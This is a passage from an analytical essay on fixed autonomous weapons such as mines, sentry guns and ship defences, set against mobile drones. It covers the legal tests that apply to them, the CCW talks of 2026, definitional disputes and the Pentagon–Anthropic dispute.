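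This position has some merit. A gun that shoots at anyone who approaches a village well already breaks the law, and a new treaty would only repeat the prohibition. More law would probably have changed little for missile defences either, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was following its rules.

States, however, have already found general law insufficient for mines. The duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers applied to every minefield of the twentieth century, but states still adopted a special protocol with figures for how soon mines must self-destruct and how many may fail to do so. Both Russia and the United States belong to it. A general duty to anticipate a weapon's effects contains no such figures, so a commander who leaves an automatic gun running for a month can always claim that he anticipated what it would do.

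Russia could answer that those rules followed decades of casualties, whereas new limits on autonomous weapons would come before the evidence. But for weapons that target people, there is already evidence from mines and the SM-70.

Existing law also differs between states. Türkiye told the group that it is not a party to the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which contains many of the detailed rules on attacks, and that it did not accept the group's wording as settled customary law. If governments disagree about what the existing rules require, calling those rules sufficient does not settle what states must do. Letting each state decide the form of human control has a similar problem, since Hawley found American officials who thought it was enough to have someone sitting at the console.

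### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group's work went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, where supporters of a treaty wanted a mandate to negotiate one. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Varella. Finland was among them, although it was then leaving the Ottawa Convention. In August 2026 the heads of the UN and the ICRC jointly repeated their call for binding rules and said a race towards more autonomy was "already well underway", as ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported. During the conference the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

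The conference decides by consensus, and it ended on 21 November without a negotiating mandate, mainly because of American and Russian opposition, according to JURIST. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law was adequate. The delegates instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. They will decide only afterwards whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

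Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted it, and the campaign called it a diluted mandate that delays a ban on weapons that target people. The group must now produce an instrument, whereas before it only had to formulate elements of one. But a state that objects to binding rules can object just as effectively in 2028. In September the Americans had asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings, and the outcome is much closer to that than to the position of Austria, which had warned that further deliberation would solve nothing.

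The instrument's effect on fixed weapons depends on two choices the group has yet to make. The group could exclude some types of weapon from the description, most obviously mines and existing air defences. It could also add an explicit ban on targeting people, which the ICRC wants and the December draft lacked. If that ban exempted mines, it would leave out almost all the autonomous weapons that now kill people on land.

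The frustrated majority could leave the CCW and write its own treaty. Supporters of a mine ban did that after the weak protocol of 1996, producing the Ottawa Convention, which the largest military powers never joined. At the September meeting, Russia, India, South Africa and South Korea warned against moving the talks or starting parallel ones. South Korea plans to use machines to guard more of its border, and it also never joined the mine ban.

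## How fixed weapons differ from mobile armed robots

The UN expert group describes autonomous weapons by what they can do, so its description covers both a drone circling over a city and a gun on a border tower. Many people see the two as very different. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017), a legal study for the Geneva Academy, observes that most commentators dislike the idea of a mobile "hunter-killer" that could attack anywhere. Supporters of autonomous weapons present a system that guards a line as defensive, limited and therefore acceptable.

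Fixed weapons themselves vary enormously:

| Weapon | What it senses | What makes it fire | Who can stop it | Where and how long it is active | Intended target | Main rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact sea mine | Impact | A hull strikes it | Nobody | At its mooring, or adrift, for years | Ships | 1907 Hague convention, if all warring states are parties; customary law |
| CAPTOR | Sound | The sound matches a hostile submarine | Nobody | Deep-sea barriers, for long periods | Submarines | Customary law |
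| SM-70 | A disturbed wire | Anyone or anything touches the wire | Officers, by switching it off beforehand | A border fence, 1971–84 | People | Human rights law |
| Super aEgis II | Heat, shape, movement | An operator approves, or the gun fires alone if the buyer chooses | The operator, except in the unsupervised mode | Borders and bases, continuously | People | General law of war, human rights law |
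| Gaza fence gun | Movement and human shapes, then a soldier's judgement | A soldier fires | The soldier and her commanders | Towers along the fence, since 2008 | People | General law of war, human rights law |
| Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode | Radar returns | A track fits the profile of a threat | A supervising operator | Ships and bases, while the mode is on | Missiles, rockets, aircraft | General law of war; Pentagon directive |
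| Pressure mine | Weight | Enough weight presses on it | Nobody | Where it lies, for decades | People or vehicles | 1996 mines protocol; Ottawa Convention for anti-personnel types |
| Gator | Magnetism or tripwires | A vehicle passes or a wire moves | Nobody | Where it lands, for 4 hours to 15 days | Vehicles and people | As for pressure mines |
| POM-3 | Footsteps | Vibrations match a signature and grow stronger | Nobody | Where it lands, for an unknown time | People | As for pressure mines |
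| PTKM-1R | Sound and vibration, then heat and radar | A vehicle matches and comes within 50 metres | Unknown | Near roads, for an unknown time | Vehicles | 1996 mines protocol |

The rules in the last column depend on the type of munition, the target, and whether there is a war. The law has no general rule for fixed weapons. The 1907 Hague convention comes closest by letting an anchored contact mine stay live for longer than an unanchored one. The 1996 mines protocol exempts some hand-laid anti-personnel mines from needing timers because they are inside a guarded fence, not because they stay in one place. The Pentagon's directive exempts some supervised weapons from senior review whether they defend a base or a moving ship.

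### Two weapons that move

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and attacks what matches its target profile. Its user launches it towards a place where the enemy may have radars. It circles there for hours, and when its sensor detects a radar signal that fits the profile, it dives into the source and explodes. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) lists it among systems similar to Phalanx. Both attack military equipment without waiting for an operator's approval. But a Phalanx crew is on the ship the weapon defends, whereas the Harpy's user may be far away and does not know which radar it will hit, or where in the search area. A radar beside a hospital gives off the same signal as one in a field. A later model, the Harop, has a camera, so an operator can look at the target and break off the attack.

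The Droid TW 12.7 is a Ukrainian ground robot with a heavy machine gun of the same calibre as the Super aEgis II's. In late 2025 Ukraine's Third Army Corps said that one had held a front-line position for 45 days without infantry, going back every couple of days for maintenance and ammunition. The claim comes from the unit itself, which had an interest in advertising the robot.

People operate the Droid remotely, as they do nearly all such machines. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, says that today's drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats need a continuous link to an operator to navigate, identify targets and fire. It calls this link their critical weakness, because jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the earth can cut it. These machines also need many people. A typical strike by one small attack drone in Ukraine takes three to six, including a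 pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack.

CSIS contradicts itself about how far automation has gone. It says that nobody has fielded a fully autonomous drone, though Russia's V2U has come closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The first statement fits better with the crews CSIS describes. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, claims that the autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in cities. That is plausible for a machine working alone, but when a piloted drone kills a civilian, someone has usually looked at the image and either misjudged it or not cared.

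### What a fixed position makes easier

Someone who sets up a fixed weapon can first find out who uses the path, at what hours, and what lies behind the place where the bullets will land. She can also choose the field of fire. According to Brehm, the operator of a Super aEgis II can set the perimeter within which it searches for targets. A gun's mounting can also stop it from turning towards a village. The Harpy's user can draw a search area on a map too, but is much less likely to know everything inside it.

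Because a fixed weapon's location is known, soldiers can also fence off the area, put up signs and warn the nearest villages. They cannot fence off the countryside beneath a circling drone, and a warning that covers hundreds of square kilometres gives people nowhere to go. Armies do not always take these precautions with fixed weapons. Brehm reports that the boundaries of the no-go areas on the Gaza side of Israel's fence were neither clearly marked nor fenced. Those areas held about 35 per cent of the Gaza Strip's farmland, according to the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, so farmers had a strong reason to go there.

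A fixed gun needs almost no navigation. A mobile robot must work out where it is, find a route and avoid obstacles, and an enemy who feeds it a false position may send it to search the wrong area. A fixed gun can also run on mains power and communicate through a buried cable. An enemy cannot jam the cable, but he can cut it or, as Hamas did, attack the communications equipment.

A reliable link to the operator weakens the case for letting a fixed gun fire by itself. The main argument for autonomy in drones is that the operator may lose contact before the drone reaches its target. For a border gun, the remaining arguments are a shortage of soldiers to watch the screens and the need for speed, which is compelling against missiles but much less so against a person on foot.

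### Long exposure, a patient enemy and changing ground

The biggest disadvantage of a fixed weapon is that it usually stays active for much longer than a mobile one. Suppose a mine beside a road stays live for 100 days while 500 civilian vehicles pass each day, and a drone spends two hours searching a large area that contains 500 civilian vehicles. Each weapon wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in 100,000, and the errors are independent.

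- The mine encounters 50,000 vehicles, so the chance that it attacks one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^50,000, or about 39 per cent.
- The drone encounters 500, so the chance is about 0.5 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and a real drone might be much worse at recognising vehicles from the air. But with these numbers, the mine would be as safe as the drone only if it were live for a single day. The mine's user knows more than the drone's user about where the attack will happen, but less about when.

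An enemy can also learn where a fixed gun is, then walk around it, shell it, or find out what triggers it and what it ignores. A mobile robot can move every night. Armies solve this problem for mines by hiding them, but that hides them from farmers too. An army that wants to surprise the enemy therefore has a reason not to give the warnings that make a fixed position safer for civilians.

The surroundings can also change after a weapon is switched on. Refugees take a new route, a bombed bridge diverts traffic, or a ceasefire sends people home, so a survey of the ground that was accurate at first may be wrong a month later. The ICRC says that such changes become more likely, and larger, when the area is bigger, the operation lasts longer and the situation is developing faster. A fixed weapon usually covers a smaller area than a mobile one, but it often operates for much longer.

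### When does the attack begin?

Most of the duties to spare civilians in war apply to "attacks", which the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. Exactly when an attack begins hardly matters if a soldier fires a rifle, but if a mine explodes two years after a soldier laid it, the start of the attack determines who had to check the target, and when.

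The ICRC counts each engagement as a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated, because that is the last point at which a human makes a choice. The user must therefore judge every possible strike in advance, which is much easier when the weapon covers one stretch of fence. This is why location matters in law even though no rule mentions fixed weapons. In an ICRC example, activating a weapon that attacks enemy troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack in a place where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, even if none ever did.

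The rival view is that an attack begins only when the weapon selects a target or fires. Brehm traces a version of it to the drafters of the protocol, who reportedly thought that an attack takes place whenever a mine directly endangers someone, but did not say when that is. If the danger begins only when a sensor detects a person, each detection is a separate attack, and somebody would have to apply the rules at that moment. Brehm thinks this would leave little or no room for autonomous weapons. But a government could use the same view to defend them, by arguing that a soldier who lays a mine has not yet attacked anyone and so has no target to check. The ICRC's reading is better on this point because it ensures that someone is responsible for applying the rules.

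The ICRC's reading is also dangerous if people treat everything after activation as one attack. *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), a conference paper, argues that counting each shot separately rules out autonomous weapons entirely, while counting each activation as a single attack permits far too much. It proposes grouping shots that are close together in time and place. On that approach, a Phalanx that destroys three missiles in a minute has probably made one attack, but a border gun that shoots two men a week apart has made two, and the commander would have to reconsider in between.

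The grouping also affects how many civilian deaths the law allows, because commanders weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. The ICRC accepts that someone who sends loitering munitions against radars as part of a larger air attack may judge each strike in light of the whole operation. But it insists that an attack must be a finite event with defined limits. A minefield that stays active for years could hardly meet that condition.

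Sari, a law professor at Exeter, disagrees with the ICRC and argues that a user cannot always finish the legal checks when activating a weapon. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding the target's legal status and identifying the particular person or object. A user who has chosen only a category, such as enemy radars, cannot complete the last step because nobody yet knows which radar the weapon will find. So the duty continues until the weapon has found its target. The assessment of civilian harm must also wait, because it depends on knowing that the target is lawful.

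The two positions overlap, since the ICRC also says that advance instructions are not enough and that attackers must cancel an attack if they learn that the target is unlawful. The difference matters most for a weapon that nobody supervises. If Sari is right, something must complete the check after activation, and a pressure plate cannot. A government could reply that the law requires only feasible precautions and that no more are feasible once the mine is in the ground. The ICRC has a good answer, which is that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. The law may therefore require the attacker to use a weapon that a person can stop.

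### Wartime rules and a border at peace

Human rights law sets a much stricter test for killing than the law of war, as the European judgment on East Germany's firing devices showed. The particular person being fired at must pose an imminent threat of death or serious injury, even if he would otherwise escape. A machine that fires at a category of people would seldom meet this peacetime test, though it might meet the wartime one.

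Brehm argues that the peacetime rule normally applies, and that the law of war displaces it only when people use a weapon to fight for one side in an armed conflict. If a state switches on a border gun in peacetime and it kills a foreign soldier, human rights law still governs the shooting. Brehm adds that the gun cannot start a war, because a war requires a human decision to wage one. Brehm may be right about the law, but the dead soldier's government may still shoot back.

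European Court of Human Rights cases about the buffer zone in Cyprus show how strict the peacetime rule is. Brehm reads them as holding that the authorities must still judge whether lethal force is absolutely necessary when a person ignores a warning, appears to carry a weapon or wears an enemy uniform. Makers of sentry guns advertise features for similar situations, such as loudspeakers, sensors for hidden explosives and software that recognises uniforms. A shot could be unlawful even if all of these worked perfectly.

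Brehm also argues that replacing guards with sentry guns removes a major justification for killing intruders. Police and border guards are allowed to shoot mainly to protect life, often their own, and guards who are no longer at the fence are not in danger. Weapons meant only to stop or disable people raise similar problems, because holding someone can amount to detention, and the state needs reasons to detain that particular person. Human Rights Watch objects that developing and using AI weapons would probably require mass surveillance. That objection is stronger against a police robot that has to recognise people in a city than against a gun overlooking an empty strip.

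The peacetime rule does not exclude every automatic shot. Brehm leaves open a case suggested by Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, in which police programme a weapon to fire at one identified hostage-taker who may appear for a fraction of a second. The police have already judged that person and keep watching, so the weapon's programming determines only when it fires.

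The looser rule does not always apply in war either. Automatic guns placed around a prisoner-of-war camp to shoot anyone who tried to escape would be one example. The Third Geneva Convention treats the use of weapons against escaping prisoners as an extreme measure that guards must precede with warnings. An authoritative commentary adds that guards may not open fire automatically, even when a prisoner crosses a line he knows he must not cross.

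### Does staying put make a weapon safer?

The best evidence that fixing a weapon in place limits the harm it does to bystanders comes from the mines off Port Arthur. A ship could avoid the anchored mines if its captain knew their positions, but drifting mines with the same crude sensor sank neutral ships far from the battle.

Yet mines are also the strongest evidence that being fixed does not make a weapon safe. In 2024, land mines hurt thousands of people who came within their reach, far more than any mobile autonomous weapon is known to have hurt. The comparison is not quite fair, because armies and armed groups have laid vast numbers of mines and used few autonomous drones. The risk from a single mine in a year may be small.

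Even fences and warnings may not be enough. In *Paşa and Erkan Erol v. Turkey*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2006, Turkish forces had laid a minefield around their own station, fenced it, put up warning signs and told the nearby village. A boy, Erkan Erol, followed his sheep into it and lost a leg. The court accepted that the mines were there to protect the station and that nobody had meant to hurt him, but it found the precautions clearly insufficient, especially on the village's grazing land, and held that Turkey had violated his right to life. Brehm concludes that if anyone's weight can set off a weapon, the state must effectively keep out everyone it may not lawfully kill, but few armies could do that for long.

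A fence also does not protect the people the weapon is meant to hit. Klaus-Dieter Baumgarten, the former commander of East Germany's border troops, told the UN Human Rights Committee that the border mines lay only in military exclusion zones, behind high fences and clear warning signs, and that people trying to cross knew the danger. Brehm notes that this closely resembles the argument for automatic sentry guns. Even if all of this was true, the victims were mostly unarmed people trying to leave the country.

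### Parked robots, waiting drones and torpedo mines

During its 45 days on the front line, the Droid TW 12.7 did the work of a sentry gun, covering a chosen field of fire from a chosen spot. If such a robot fired by itself, its user could survey the ground as carefully as she would for a gun on a tower, but under the ICRC's view she would have to judge all the possible strikes again each time it moved. Patrol robots are harder to assess. Israel's Guardium, an unmanned vehicle used along the Gaza and Lebanese borders, follows routes set in advance, but Brehm describes research on swarms whose patrol paths result from how the robots interact. A commander could limit such a swarm to an area but could not predict where each robot would be.

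In Ukraine, both armies land small attack drones beside roads, where they wait with their motors off until a vehicle comes. If a pilot watches through the camera and decides to attack, the drone is a remotely controlled weapon. If a sensor activates the drone and software chooses the vehicle, it works much like an anti-vehicle mine. The 1996 protocol defines a mine as a munition placed on or near the ground that explodes because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this covers a munition that first takes off and chases its target. The Pentagon's law of war manual, which Brehm quotes, applies the rules on mines to any autonomous weapon that fits the definition. The answer would also decide whether the weapon needed senior review, since the Pentagon's directive covers loitering munitions but excludes mines. A small drone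 could attack only until its battery ran out, which would happen soon, but the explosive would remain by the road.

CAPTOR raises the opposite problem because it is a fixed weapon whose munition moves. If its torpedo could travel five kilometres in any direction, a single mine would threaten nearly 80 square kilometres of sea. To judge every possible strike in advance, the navy would have to consider everything that might enter that area, not just the spot where the mine is anchored. The 1907 Hague convention forbids torpedoes that remain dangerous after missing their target, but it has no rule for the capsule that releases the torpedo, because CAPTOR is not a contact mine.

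## Why mines and sentry guns are often left out of the debate

Most public debate about autonomous weapons is about robots and drones, often ones that nobody has built yet. Mines seem to get much less attention, although they have hurt far more people than any other autonomous weapon. How much fixed weapons are overlooked depends on the weapon and on who is arguing.

### Do people overlook them?

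Specialists know that fixed autonomous weapons exist. UNODA and the ICRC count mines among them, and Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found that at least 30 countries had or were developing automatic defences like Phalanx. Mines themselves have also drawn public attention. More than a thousand organisations joined the campaign to ban them in the 1990s, and Princess Diana publicised it.

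Mines were overlooked specifically in the debate about autonomous weapons. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) reviewed the legal debate over a ban and found that almost everyone on both sides assumed no autonomous weapons existed yet. Human Rights Watch had written in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons "do not exist yet", and two legal scholars who opposed a ban wrote that none had "even left the drawing board".

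Some journalists noticed that the debate left out mines. When Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on killer robots in 2013, Kelsey Atherton objected in Popular Science's *UN Expert Worries About Killer Robots, Ignores The Ones That Already Exist* that land mines also kill when certain conditions are met. In the magazine's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, Atherton wrote that mines are autonomous and lethal, "though no one really thinks of them as killer robots".

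There is little systematic evidence on how often mines and sentry guns are overlooked. Nobody appears to have counted how often news articles about autonomous weapons mention them, and surveys have mostly asked about other things. A 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, cited by Crootof, found the strongest opposition to autonomous weapons among active-duty troops. *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), an academic collection, includes a survey of how familiar people are with stories about weaponised AI. The answers to these surveys don't show whether respondents were thinking of a mine, a Phalanx or a film robot.

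Campaigners did mention missile defences and sentry guns. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), the report that brought the proposed ban to wide attention, described defences that respond automatically to incoming munitions. It treated them as precursors to fully autonomous weapons, although Phalanx had been at sea for 32 years by then. South Korea's sentry guns have probably had more attention than their record deserves, since they have no known victims.

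### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth then told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the episode suggests that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

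In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the company's chief executive defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely" and automatically select and engage targets. He said they might prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI was not reliable enough to power them. He described weapons in Ukraine as partially autonomous and did not mention mines, sentry guns or ship defences.

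Missile defence nevertheless became central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, asked whether Claude could help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. A defence official said Amodei had replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let Claude be used for missile defence.

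Michael gave his side in a podcast, which SecurityWeek covered in *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He described a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond, and a laser that shot down drones by itself over a base full of sleeping soldiers. He said Anthropic had offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but that exceptions would not work because he could not predict every use of AI over the next twenty years. Anthropic disputed parts of his account.

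The debate was mostly about future weapons, such as Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, and weapons already in service hardly came up. The Pentagon's chief spokesman said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He presumably meant weapons without human involvement, because by the definition in its own directive, the department has had autonomous weapons at sea since 1980. The Congressional Research Service explained the categories of autonomy to lawmakers but named no fielded weapon as an example.

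Leaving mines and sentry guns out of the debate was partly reasonable. As far as the public knows, the Pentagon has not put Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon, and doubts about such models don't apply to a pressure plate or the radar software in a Phalanx. But considering existing defences would have helped the two sides with the question they got stuck on. The Pentagon's directive already exempts supervised base defences from senior review, and Michael's laser nearly fits that exemption, although an operator would have to stay alert at a console. The two sides could have started from a rule about targets and supervision instead of negotiating one scenario at a time.

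Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had overseen the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, made a related complaint in Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview about the dispute. He said people often forget how much autonomy modern weapons already have, and that some 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. He thought Anthropic's position was reasonable but objected to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because, he said, nobody knows what it means.

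### "Automatic" and "autonomous"

Many writers exclude existing weapons by calling them automatic. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch relied on a distinction by Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor who supports a ban. He defines an automatic robot as one that carries out programmed moves in a structured environment, and an autonomous robot as one that uses its sensors to adjust to an open environment. Crootof objects that a stationary gun would then change category when soldiers moved it, and that nobody could enforce a ban on that basis. It is also hard to say what would count as a structured environment in a war.

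The British defence ministry used a much narrower definition in 2011, reserving "autonomous" for machines that understand a situation as well as a human does. Britain could then promise not to use autonomous weapons without giving anything up.

Crootof proposed defining an autonomous weapon as one that draws conclusions from the information it gathers and then independently selects and attacks targets. Her definition includes Phalanx and the PMK-2, a torpedo mine similar to CAPTOR that Russia and China had in service when she wrote. She classes an ordinary land mine as automated, like a tripwire gun, because it only reacts to a trigger. A mine that could distinguish whether a child or a tank had set it off would be autonomous. The PTKM-1R, which compares a vehicle's sound with a database, should also count as autonomous on that test.

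She concedes that the line may be arbitrary, since a mine that explodes when stepped on looks like a cruder version of one that first weighs whatever stepped on it. Scharre and Horowitz also found no clear boundaries between "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous".

Crootof's article, which sets out to show that killer robots already exist, therefore leaves out the kind that kills the most people, and this affects its conclusions. She argues that states use autonomous weapons "with little critique", that this undermines the claim that such weapons are inherently unlawful, and that states are unlikely to give them up. But if anti-personnel mines count as autonomous weapons, one kind has attracted fierce criticism for decades, and most states have renounced it. Her argument still holds for Phalanx, which can attack missiles without endangering many civilians.

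Imprecise terms also confuse officials. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* criticizes policy briefings and military planning for mixing up "automatic", "remote" and "autonomous". In its 2026 note, the Congressional Research Service contrasted fully autonomous weapons with supervised ones. Crootof had warned eleven years earlier against separating the two, because the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes supervised ones. A member of Congress who read the note could easily conclude that the definition does not cover Phalanx.

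The documents show how definitions of autonomous weapons leave fixed weapons out of the debate. Vocabulary is a weaker explanation of why this happens, because writers choose their definitions. Someone who wants to keep the Phalanx naval gun has a reason to call it automatic rather than autonomous. So does a campaigner who wants to ban killer robots without fighting the navies that use it.

### Film robots and photographs of victims

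Pictures probably influence the public more than definitions do. Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that the phrase "autonomous weapons" makes most people think of the Terminator. CNAS's *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014) begins with the menacing robots of film and television, then turns to whether homing torpedoes, which date from the Second World War, are killer robots too. In a 2020 comparison of the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier campaigns, the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer observed that news items on the subject routinely carry a picture of the Terminator.

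These are experts' impressions of the public, not measurements. Experts have also pictured robots. Crootof quotes Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC as saying in 2013 that a truly autonomous weapon suggested "a mobile system with some form of artificial intelligence". The ICRC now counts land mines as autonomous weapons, although they do not move and usually contain no AI.

The public image of a weapon can change, as it has for mines. People condemned mines as barbarous and cowardly when they first appeared on nineteenth-century battlefields, but grudgingly came to accept them as ordinary defensive weapons. In the 1990s campaigners overturned that view with photographs of people who had lost limbs and figures from field hospitals. Those photographs, which look nothing like a killer robot, became the public image of a mine.

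### Separate treaties and familiar weapons

Mines already had their own treaties and campaigners when talks on autonomous weapons began. Human Rights Watch helped to launch the campaign against mines in 1992 and took up autonomous weapons twenty years later, so its staff are very unlikely to have overlooked mines by accident. They had good reason to concentrate on weapons that no treaty covered. Heyns could give the same reason, since most countries had banned anti-personnel mines long before he called for a moratorium.

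This is the best explanation for why anti-personnel mines are left out of the debate. It is weaker for anti-vehicle mines, which have much looser rules, and does not work for sentry guns, which have no treaty of their own.

Governments also want to keep the weapons that protect their ships and bases. Rosert and Sauer report that opponents of a ban have dismissed the UN talks as premature on the grounds that autonomous weapons do not exist yet, so leaving existing weapons out of the debate has helped them. It is harder to prove that any government chose its definition of autonomous weapons for that purpose. The United States openly classes supervised defences as autonomous and exempts them instead of calling them something else. Campaigners also have reasons to leave these weapons alone. Crootof found that both sides seemed willing to exempt defensive systems with a person in the loop.

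Bode and Huelss ask how autonomous weapons change what people regard as an appropriate use of force. Long use makes a practice seem normal, and Sauer relies on this kind of acceptance in his case for smarter anti-tank mines. Horowitz gives the example of a pilot who fires a radar-guided missile at what he believes is an enemy radar. The missile later switches on its seeker and destroys a radar that it detects, and nobody checks at that point whether the radar stands on a school. Horowitz says this has been the status quo since the 1980s.

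Familiar weapons can still be banned. Governments agreed to ban anti-personnel mines only five years after the campaign against them began. Phalanx may seem normal partly because it is useful and has had few accidents.

Sentry guns are often left out because a soldier normally fires them. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a law journal article, separates the South Korean and Israeli guns from autonomous weapons for this reason. The distinction is correct under the ICRC's definition, so leaving them out is not an oversight.

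Crootof replies that a weapon should be classified by what it can do, and compares these guns to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. A Roomba has one mode for cleaning a dirty spot where its owner places it and another for covering a whole room by itself. It is still an autonomous robot even if its owner only ever uses the first mode. By that test, as under the Pentagon's directive, the Super aEgis II is autonomous. Crootof says the same of the SGR-A1, but the evidence that it had an automatic mode is weak.

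She also treats a weapon as effectively autonomous if a person approves each shot without enough time to assess the target. That is a serious concern with missile defences, but less so at a border, where an operator usually has more time.

### Is the mine ban a poor model?

Rosert and Sauer argue that campaigners have copied the mine ban too closely. "Mines maim civilians" was a simple message about a recognisable object that caused a characteristic injury. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely controlled one. Mines also plainly violated the principle of distinction, whereas the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers could stop being true as the machines improve.

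They wanted campaigners to argue instead that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity, and to demand a legal requirement of human control rather than a ban. They also wanted to try to get the CCW to decide by majority vote, because they thought the campaign could not succeed elsewhere with so few supporting states and no influential government leading it. Many more states have since backed the campaign, but the CCW still decides by consensus.

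Rosert and Sauer are right that autonomy is much harder to recognise than a mine. But part of the contrast they draw depends on not counting mines as autonomous weapons. They say that autonomous weapons have produced neither gruesome pictures of victims nor data exposing a global crisis. If victim-activated mines count, such pictures and data exist.

The appeal to dignity also fits badly with Sauer's view that a tripwire mine is not autonomous because it selects nothing. Someone who walks into a tripwire dies without any person having decided it, just like someone shot by a robot. If the objection applies only to machines that select, it applies to a weapon designed to distinguish soldiers from farmers but not to one that makes no such distinction. Sauer can correctly reply that the law already condemns the tripwire mine on other grounds, but then the objection in the worst cases does not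 rest on dignity.

The mine ban is a better model for the ICRC's narrower aim of banning autonomous weapons that target people. An inspector would still have to examine a gun's software to tell whether it targets people, but the category's central cases are clear.

### Does the omission matter?

Horowitz thinks that counting existing weapons as autonomous makes it harder to discuss what AI should not do. He says attempts to set limits can inadvertently cover weapons that are more accurate than their predecessors and generally make civilian casualties less likely. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he called the concept of lethal autonomous weapons "extremely broad" and divided it into munitions, platforms and operational systems.

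The philosopher Peter Asaro's broad definition of autonomous weapons covers any automated system that can start using lethal force without a person's specific, conscious and deliberate decision. Crootof complains that this puts the crudest land mine in the same category as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A single set of detailed rules for both would be nearly useless, since a requirement to test how software behaves against a cunning enemy can't apply to a mine triggered by a spring.

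A broad definition of autonomous weapons does not require a single set of rules. The ICRC, for example, proposes banning some of these weapons and limiting others. The practical drawback is political, because a government may stop listening if it hears its ship defences called killer robots.

The main reason to include fixed weapons in the debate is that they provide evidence. People who treat autonomous weapons as hypothetical ask whether anyone could be held responsible for a killing, whether a supervisor would notice a mistake, and whether a weapon would really switch itself off. German judges, the Patriot inquiries and the clearance teams in Kuwait have already dealt with versions of these questions. Even Horowitz's main worry, that senior commanders will trust AI tools too much, has a precedent. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had learned in training to trust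 the machine.

We can learn little from a century of mines about software that learns or about large language models, and Patriot's operators had a different task from generals choosing between plans. Opponents of a ban can also cite mines. Atherton did so to argue against a moratorium, on the grounds that future robots would probably be more discriminating. They probably would be, but a weapon can be much better than a land mine and still be unacceptable.

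Leaving anti-personnel mines to their own treaty does little harm, provided that people still learn from them. It matters more when weapons that neither debate covers properly are left out, such as the PTKM-1R and Hammerhead, which fall outside the Ottawa Convention. If the UN group excluded everything called a mine, its new rules would not cover these two either, although both select targets with the kind of sensors and software that the rules are meant to address.
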